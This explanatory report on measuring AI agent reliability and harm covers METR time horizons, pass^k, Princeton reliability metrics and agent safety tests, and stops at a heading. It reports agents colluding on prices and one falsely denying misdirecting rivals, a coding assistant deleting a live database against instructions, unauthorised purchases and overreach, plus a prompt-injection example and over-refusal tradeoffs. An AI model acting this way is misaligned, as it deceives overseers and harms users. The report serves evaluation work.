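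Since staff don't watch the work, they rely on the agent's reports. A tester can check a report against the log for accuracy and completeness. If a monthly report contains 50 checkable statements and the log confirms 46, the report is 92% accurate. If the log also shows 20 events that staff needed to know about, such as failed courier bookings, and the report mentions 13 of them, it is 65% complete. The tester needs both measures because an agent can score very well on accuracy by reporting almost nothing. The log should come from the scaffold and the payment system, because an agent that keeps its own log may make the same mistake in the log and the report.

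### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how big a single job an agent can manage, which the previous measures don't cover. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds some details and the mathematics.

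1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in total. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure.
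3. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers inspect suspicious runs for gaming and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the numbers that METR fits for each agent. Every doubling of t lowers the left side by β. At 50% the left side is zero, so if h is the 50% horizon, the formula becomes

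ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t).

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.7. For 80% success, the left side is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task must be 1.98 doublings shorter than 4 hours, and 4/2^1.98 is about 1 hour. The same calculation gives the agent's horizon at other levels of reliability.

| Required success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
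| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 2.5 minutes |

A 50% chance on the curve describes success across tasks of a given length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

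### Task length and running time

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 4 hours might take an agent less than an hour. An agent with a very short horizon can also run all night on easy tasks.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Most of a month's work at the returns desk can be divided the same way. If a clerk needs ten minutes per return, 200 returns a day for 30 days count as 6,000 ten-minute tasks.

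The illustrative curve predicts about 96% success on a ten-minute task, which would mean roughly 8 failed returns a day and over 230 in the month. This estimate is rough because returns are quite unlike programming tasks. It also leaves out the promises, changed facts and unfinished cases that connect one return to another and make the month harder than a single day. A long time horizon is weak evidence that an agent can keep track of those.

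### Estimates for the newest models

By spring 2026, the 228 tasks could no longer measure the best agents reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, at 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy," the newsletter Understanding AI reports.

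METR needs tasks an agent fails as well as tasks it passes. If an agent solves nearly everything, the data don't show where its success rate drops.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes a new suite that adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier doubling time was seven months, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, emptysqua.re's review of METR's original paper. Task length grows 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 10-fold at the newer one.

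The "working week" figure is less reliable than the older ones in one respect, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and more so each time the horizon doubles. A comment under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may move to measures that are easier to extend but aren't in human hours. METR might then be able to tell how much AI speeds up research, but not whether a model's horizon exceeds, say, 200 hours.

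### Objections to the time horizon

Errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and tasks with few measurements. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 4-hour horizon could be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

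Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. They reanalysed 26 models with a flexible curve in place of the straight line and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and current horizons are well above the flat stretch, so the finding mainly affects how to read the older part of the chart.

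A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too clean. Each has complete instructions and is scored automatically, while real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and other people. METR largely agrees. It compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of a scoring program. It responds that other fields show similar exponential trends, though with very different horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also stresses the need to define the task distribution that a measurement covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* is more cautious about the trend, noting that progress may have accelerated less on tasks that are harder to check.

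Critics also object to the 50% threshold, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher thresholds. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR's reply is useful for judging how fast agents are improving, but it doesn't help an employer decide what to delegate today, because the longest task it can safely hand over depends heavily on how many failures it can accept.

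### A simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench, by the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business in which each decision affects later ones. The agent has to manage stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a run lasts a simulated year and uses many millions of tokens. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and deliveries can be late. The headline score is an average over five runs.

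A money balance is an attractive metric for long runs because it adds up the effects of many small decisions. An agent that forgets an order or misjudges a supplier in March will have less to spend in April. But a tester can't tell from the balance which decision went wrong, and an average over five runs may hide a run that collapsed.

The balance also leaves out how the agent earned the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Because the agents were competing, these results aren't comparable with scores from agents that run a machine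 alone.

Futurism describes a competitive run in which Claude deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, several simulated months later, falsely denied it. Staff could detect the false denial only by checking the earlier messages. Andon Labs' runs don't show whether Claude was concealing its actions or had lost the record of them, but staff who relied on its account would be misinformed either way. To measure how often agents' reports are wrong, testers would have to compare many reports with the logs, including reports that raise no suspicion.

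According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, the models knew they were in a simulation, and it's unclear whether they would act the same way with real customers. The shop could check by running its agent first on copies of real past requests, and then on a small share of live returns with a low spending limit.

### Tests on professional work

Some organisations now test agents on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works, and compared the results with the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. None met it, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An employer's standard is partly a matter of taste, and one research organisation is a narrow sample. But this test comes much closer than a programming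 benchmark to measuring whether an agent's work is good enough for an employer to use.

OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates this gap using internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the internal time horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice.

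The ratios are probably exaggerated, because Naam compared the internal data with estimates converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than with METR's measurements of the same models. Naam also lists an objection from critics that employees may ask for things no agent could do, for instance because the request depends on a file the agent can't open.

Impossible requests lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length, the agent has to succeed on 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the agent with the 4-hour 50% horizon, this cuts the 80% horizon from 1 hour to 15 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls to 2.8 hours. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to 3 minutes, and at 20% the agent can't reach the 80% threshold at any length.

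A modest share of impossible requests could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the agent is no worse at the rest. The gap would still matter to an employer, who has to deal with those requests too. A company that measures its own horizon should count impossible requests separately and report both the 50% and 80% horizons.

### Work with no automatic check

Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works best where a program can check for success, as in mathematics and coding, but many important tasks have no answer that a program can verify. For example, it's much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

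METR's November update includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so a design can evidently reach that bar without being one METR would use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

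*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor, speaking to MIT Technology Review, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was unsurprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks.

METR's results clearly support a gap between models' performance on checkable tasks and on hard-to-verify ones. Whether the gap is growing is harder to establish, because one side is measured in hours and the other by whether a reviewer judges that the work meets a standard. Naam's ratios use a common unit, and by Faisal's account they roughly tripled between June and November, but they have the problems with conversion and impossible tasks. Models may be improving quickly at both kinds of work, and faster at the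 checkable kind. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to measure.

When no database state can show whether an agent's work is right, a tester has to use people's judgment and make it as fair as possible. Suppose a shop asks its agent, at the end of the month, to propose a better returns policy. Two managers could rate the proposal alongside others from two experienced clerks, without knowing who wrote each one. If the managers disagree about the clerks' proposals as much as about the agent's, their ratings are too noisy to support a conclusion. Even a clear preference would be provisional, since the shop would have to try the new policy for several months to learn whether it kept customers and saved money.

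## Reliability over repeated and disturbed runs

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it can work unsupervised. Suppose two agents that process a shop's returns each handle 180 of 200 test requests correctly, a success rate of 90%. The first always fails on the same 20, which all involve discounted sets, so the shop can send discounted sets to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails on a different 20 each time, and nobody knows beforehand which requests need a clerk.

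### pass@k and pass^k

Running each request several times separates the two agents. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

At 90% per run, all eight of eight runs succeed only 43% of the time (0.9^8), while at least one almost always does.

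| Agent | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 10% of requests | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Has a 10% chance of failing on every request | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |

A tester has to calculate both metrics for each task and then average over tasks. Raising the overall 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for the first agent too.

pass@k suits work in which a failed attempt does no harm and something can pick out the successful one. A coding agent can write eight repairs, for example, and a good set of tests can choose between them. The returns agent gets no such choice, because its first attempt may already have paid the wrong amount. If eight customers report the same broken kettle, each gets one attempt, and pass^8 is the chance that all eight receive the right refund. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu (2026) describes in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The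 Database Disagreed*, asks whether an agent can leave the right records twenty times in a row. An agent with a 90% success rate would manage that 12% of the time. To manage it 90% of the time, it would need about 99.5% per run.

Real agents usually fall between the two in the table. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, ran 739 questions about product documentation ten times each through a deployed system. The system found the correct page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions, in only some runs for 18.5%, and in none for 30.6%. If it had had the same 60% chance on every question, it would have found the page in all ten runs for less than 1% of them. Most of its failures were therefore consistent, which makes them easier to plan around. A small difference, in how many searches the agent launched at its first step, accounted for 20.1% of the pairs of runs that diverged.

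### What safety engineers measure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), is the fullest attempt to measure reliability beyond average performance. They surveyed fields such as aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and rail signalling, and found the same four concerns in all of them. Flight-critical software has to behave identically every time (consistency). Aircraft sensors have to work under extreme temperatures and vibration (robustness). Nuclear engineers model how a reactor could fail and how likely each failure is (predictability). Aviation sets its strictest limits for the most catastrophic failures (safety).

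An average may not reflect any of the four. Rabanser and colleagues cite New York City's business chatbot as an example of poor consistency because it gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

They measure the four concerns with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes the two safety metrics.

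### Consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the task scores

(2p − 1)².

| Success rate on the task | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8² | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0² | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.8)² | 0.64 |

An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The metric is designed to measure something other than ability, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

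The formula corrects a statistical error in the first version of the study, which gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results page, explains the error. Older figures, such as the range of 30% to 75% in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *New Paper*, aren't comparable with current ones. The corrected score is still somewhat too high because the study runs each task only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run will sometimes get five matching results, so it would average 0.20 rather than 0.

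Three more metrics compare how the runs unfold:

- **Mix of actions.** This is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon distance between pairs of runs, which is 0 if both use each type of action equally often and 1 if they share none.
- **Order of actions.** This is 1 minus the edit distance between two runs' sequences, divided by the length of the longer one.
- **Use of resources.** This is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over quantities such as cost, time and number of calls. If three identical returns cost 10p, 10p and 40p, the CV for cost is 0.71 and the score is 0.49.

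Varied paths can be a strength. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be much use, and an agent that knows several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the path metrics where variety is welcome. Variety helps most where pass@k is the right metric, because eight identical attempts are no better than one, but variety in the outcome is a risk when each customer gets a single attempt.

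The order metric is rather crude even for the returns agent. In the six-step return of three items, a run that swaps the stock check and the courier booking changes two of the six positions and scores 0.67. A run that swaps the courier booking and the refund also scores 0.67, although the agent then issues the refund before booking a courier.

### Robustness

A robustness score is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the returns agent succeeds on 124 of 200 requests under normal conditions and on 108 when customers phrase them differently, its robustness to rewording is 108/124 = 0.87. The ratio can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording causes ten new failures and fixes ten old ones, the score is still 1.

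Rabanser and colleagues disturb runs in three ways. They use GPT-4o to rewrite each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They change the format of the data and tools, for instance by renaming a field or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also make tool calls fail, mostly through timeouts and server errors.

Twelve of the 15 agents in the study score at least 0.95 for handling failing tools, but the test may be too gentle. The fault injector makes 20% of calls fail, then, according to the published pseudocode, retries each of them up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2% of calls, would return an error to the agent. The scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a long outage, such as a shop's payment system going down for an hour.

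Agents handle rewording less well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Some of the difficulty could come from rewrites that change the meaning. In one published example, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags in total, which might include hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results.

### Predictability and calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ask each agent for a number from 0 to 100 after it finishes a task. Princeton University's *Methodology* then sorts the answers into ten bands of confidence:

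Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in band b − average confidence in band b|,

where n_b of the N tasks fall in band b.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent can achieve it by reporting its average success rate every time. Discrimination measures whether the agent's confidence is higher on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the successful task has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

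The Brier score reflects both. It is normally the average squared gap between confidence and result, so lower is better, but the study subtracts it from 1:

Brier = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Here c_i is the confidence on task i, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose two agents each get 160 of 200 returns right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% on all 200 | 95% on 160, 20% on 40 |
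| Correct | 160 of the 200 | 152 of the 160, 8 of the 40 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Brier | 0.84 | 0.93 |

If the shop accepts errors in 5% of the returns that nobody reviews, it can let agent B handle 160 alone and send the other 40 to a clerk. With agent A, a clerk has to review every return, because the agent's confidence can't be used to pick out a group with an error rate below 20%. The shop can therefore give B more autonomy, although the two agents are equally accurate. B's confidence percentages don't have to be correct. As long as B is more confident about the returns it is more likely to get right, the shop can set the cut-off from its own records.

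Current agents mostly resemble A. In the study's customer-service tasks, every agent was overconfident, and for most, picking the most confident runs worked no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents reported their confidence after finishing the task, which is too late to stop a wrong refund. The shop would have to ask for the agent's confidence before the payment, or have the agent work out each large refund twice on a copy of the database and call a clerk if the amounts differ. The second method would catch errors that vary between runs but miss any mistake the agent makes every time.

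### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from *τ*-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold and as little randomness as the models' settings allowed, so agents in ordinary use may be less reliable.

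The tracker's table shows how little some of the scores depend on accuracy:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Agent with the highest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All consistency metrics | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Predictability (Brier) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
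| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The most accurate agent is barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Across repeated runs, all 15 agents are more consistent in their mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

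Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on *τ*-bench and hardly any on GAIA. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by 63 points and reliability by 16. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the least accurate agent already scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves only 0.31 to gain. Reliability still lags when measured against the room for improvement, but by less. The most accurate agent gains about half of the available 0.31, while its error rate is about three quarters lower than the least accurate agent's.

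The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, some of which were in a file the agents could open and others of which were on public websites.

Newer models don't have scores on these metrics yet, but other tests suggest that the problem persists. The best score on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time, is 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks modelled on real, anonymised requests (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). Agents built on the leading models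 fail to fully complete about four in ten of them (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). GPT-6 Astra came first among 12 models, but results were inconsistent across the 53,100 runs (Radar Digital, 2026, *ShellBench*).

### Whether reliability is separate from capability

Rabanser and colleagues' table only partly supports their description of the reliability dimensions as independent of capability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, most of which comes from the Brier score. From the least to the most accurate agent, consistency and robustness each rise by 0.05, while predictability rises by 0.38.

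A Brier score, scaled here so that higher is better, can rise even when an agent gets no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of them, and 0.83 if a better model raises that to 80%. Discrimination, which measures whether confidence is higher on successful tasks than on failed ones, is a better test of this ability, and it has improved much less.

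The claim is better supported for outcome consistency. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how consistently it fails on the same tasks. But the range narrows as accuracy rises, and an agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81. The study acknowledges that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but notes that current agents are far from perfect.

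In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that separate reliability metrics would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. For a shop with 200 returns a day, that means between one failure every five days and one every 500 days. They doubt that LLM agents are on course for this. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. That seems a sensible guess, though two years of data are too little to confirm or refute it.

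### Turning scores into a decision

Reliability engineers normally want more than a profile of scores. They define reliability as the probability that a system does its job for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) want to apply this standard to AI, with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will meet, and evidence for the exact version in use. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and calls a person.

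In response to the classical definition, Rabanser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents don't yet have a fixed range of requests or an agreed list of what counts as failure, so researchers should start by measuring what they can. That is reasonable for someone comparing models for unknown purposes, who can't specify the conditions. The shop can use the classical definition because it knows what a wrong refund is and has records of what its customers ask for.

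The shop also shouldn't rely on a single overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* keeps the metrics separate and has testers set a minimum for each one before the runs begin. A minimum of 0.7 for discrimination would rule out the most accurate agent in the Princeton study, even though its overall score of 0.85 looks good. The minimums should be higher for an agent that works alone than for one whose refunds all need a clerk's approval.

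Pan and colleagues add that evidence goes out of date when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. An agent that learns from its own notes changes every day. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests of two methods for this kind of learning several times and shuffled the tasks. They found that learning could amplify the differences between runs, and that the agents' improvement depended heavily on task order. Earlier tests had often used a default order that happened to work like a course of lessons. If the returns agent keeps notes, running one request eight times on a fresh copy won't show how reliable it is by the end of the month. The tester has to repeat the whole month several times, with the customers arriving in a different order each time.

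## Harm done by an agent's actions

A success rate counts every failure equally. An agent that handles product returns fails one task if it forgets to send a return label, and also if it emails a customer's address to a stranger. A clerk can send the label later, but nobody can undo the disclosure. Testers therefore measure harm separately from success.

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when users act on their output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation.

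Harmful actions have four main sources. An agent that refuses every task does no harm, so the table pairs each safety metric with a second metric for how much the agent's caution reduces its usefulness.

| Source of harm | In the shop | Safety measure | Report it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | A customer asks for another customer's address | Harmful requests refused ÷ harmful requests | Permitted requests completed ÷ permitted requests |
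| Instructions hidden in data | Text in a returns form tells the agent to refund twice | Successful attacks ÷ attacks | Assigned tasks completed during attacks ÷ assigned tasks |
| Going beyond the task | The agent refunds the kettle and also cancels the customer's other order | Runs with an unauthorised action ÷ all runs | Needless questions ÷ runs that needed no question |
| An ordinary mistake | It refunds £540 instead of £54 | Rule violations, by severity | Success rate |

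### Harmful requests

AgentHarm, an early benchmark in this area, tests whether agents comply with harmful requests. Developers now run similar tests before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a test in Claude Code with 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for help with malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as requests to check a website for vulnerabilities. Each model attempted every prompt ten times, without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

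| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 83.6% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Permitted requests completed | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 96.9% |

Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 refused about 41 more of the 610 malicious attempts and failed about 8 more of the 610 permitted ones. Malicious requests are a smaller share of real use than of this test, where they made up half. If 1% of 100,000 sensitive security requests were malicious, Mythos 5.1 would refuse 67 more malicious requests and fail nearly 1,300 more permitted ones. At that rate, it would be the better choice only if a malicious request that gets through does at least 19 times as much harm as a needless failure, which is plausible for malware. The estimate is rough because a single prompt that failed in eight of its ten runs could account for the whole difference on permitted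 requests.

Other models show the same tradeoff between helping with permitted tasks and refusing malicious ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious ones at the lowest. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more permitted ones. A developer who published only one of the two rates could present either result as progress.

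Anthropic's test of computer-use agents has 112 harmful tasks, in areas such as surveillance and large-scale abuse, and no permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, the reverse of their order in Claude Code. Without permitted tasks, it's impossible to tell whether Opus 5 is better at identifying harmful tasks in this setting or just refuses more tasks of any kind. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how far the agent got when it didn't refuse, so a tester should check whether it completed the task.

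### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed, including the returns agent.

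AgentDojo, one of the first benchmarks for such attacks, separates the task the user assigned from actions that go beyond it, so a tester can score both. Suppose the shop hides instructions in 100 genuine returns forms. The agent obeys the hidden text in 2 cases, completes the return properly in 70, and abandons the other 28 because the form looks suspicious. The attack success rate is only 2%, but if the agent normally completes 90 of these returns, the attacks have stopped 20 customers from getting their refunds.

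A newer test is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. It has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm such as leaked data or unintended payments. People wrote the attacks for public competitions, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model on this benchmark.

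Comparisons between developers are less reliable. Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic's models also ran with filters that could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so their scores reflect the whole product as well as the model being tested.

The attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

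If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.822^10, or 86%. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so attacks must almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. Anyone can send the shop repeated returns forms under different names, so the shop should use the rate after many attempts and find out which situations are vulnerable.

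### Going beyond the task

An agent can also take actions that serve the goal but that the user never approved, even when the request is legitimate and nobody is attacking the agent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

The test is difficult to write because the permitted scope has to be in the grader but not in the prompt. If the prompt tells the returns agent to refund the kettle and leave the other order alone, the test measures whether the agent follows an explicit instruction, and the shop doesn't learn whether it would have left the other order alone without being told.

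*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 executable tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises the results for four models in three scaffolds, each with two reasoning settings. The agents acted without authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, which suggests that good defences against attackers leave most of the problem unsolved. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often.

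An LLM judge decides whether an action exceeded the agent's permission. In a validation sample, it agreed with a person on 97% of verdicts. Where they disagreed, the judge counted information from the context as within the agent's scope, while the person read the permission more narrowly. Some of the boundaries are unclear to people too, so a gap of a few points between two agents may reflect how the judge interpreted those boundaries.

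*DelegationBench* criticizes AuthorizationBench for measuring only one kind of error, overstepping. An agent that asked permission for everything would never overstep, but it would be useless to a shop with 200 returns a day. *DelegationBench* also separates missing permission from missing information. The returns agent may know which order to refund and how much to pay, but still need permission because the amount is above £50.

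A test can measure missed overreach and blocked necessary work together if it includes both kinds of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 necessary and 7 overreaching. If a set of rules stops 6 of the 7 but also 4 of the 11, it prevents 86% of the overreach and blocks 36% of the necessary work.

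The study sorts consequences into spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The first three categories each included both necessary actions and overreach, so banning any of them outright would have blocked useful work. In the study, all access to private information was overreach, but a total ban would stop the shop's agent from reading the customer's address it needs to print a label.

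### Ordinary mistakes and their severity

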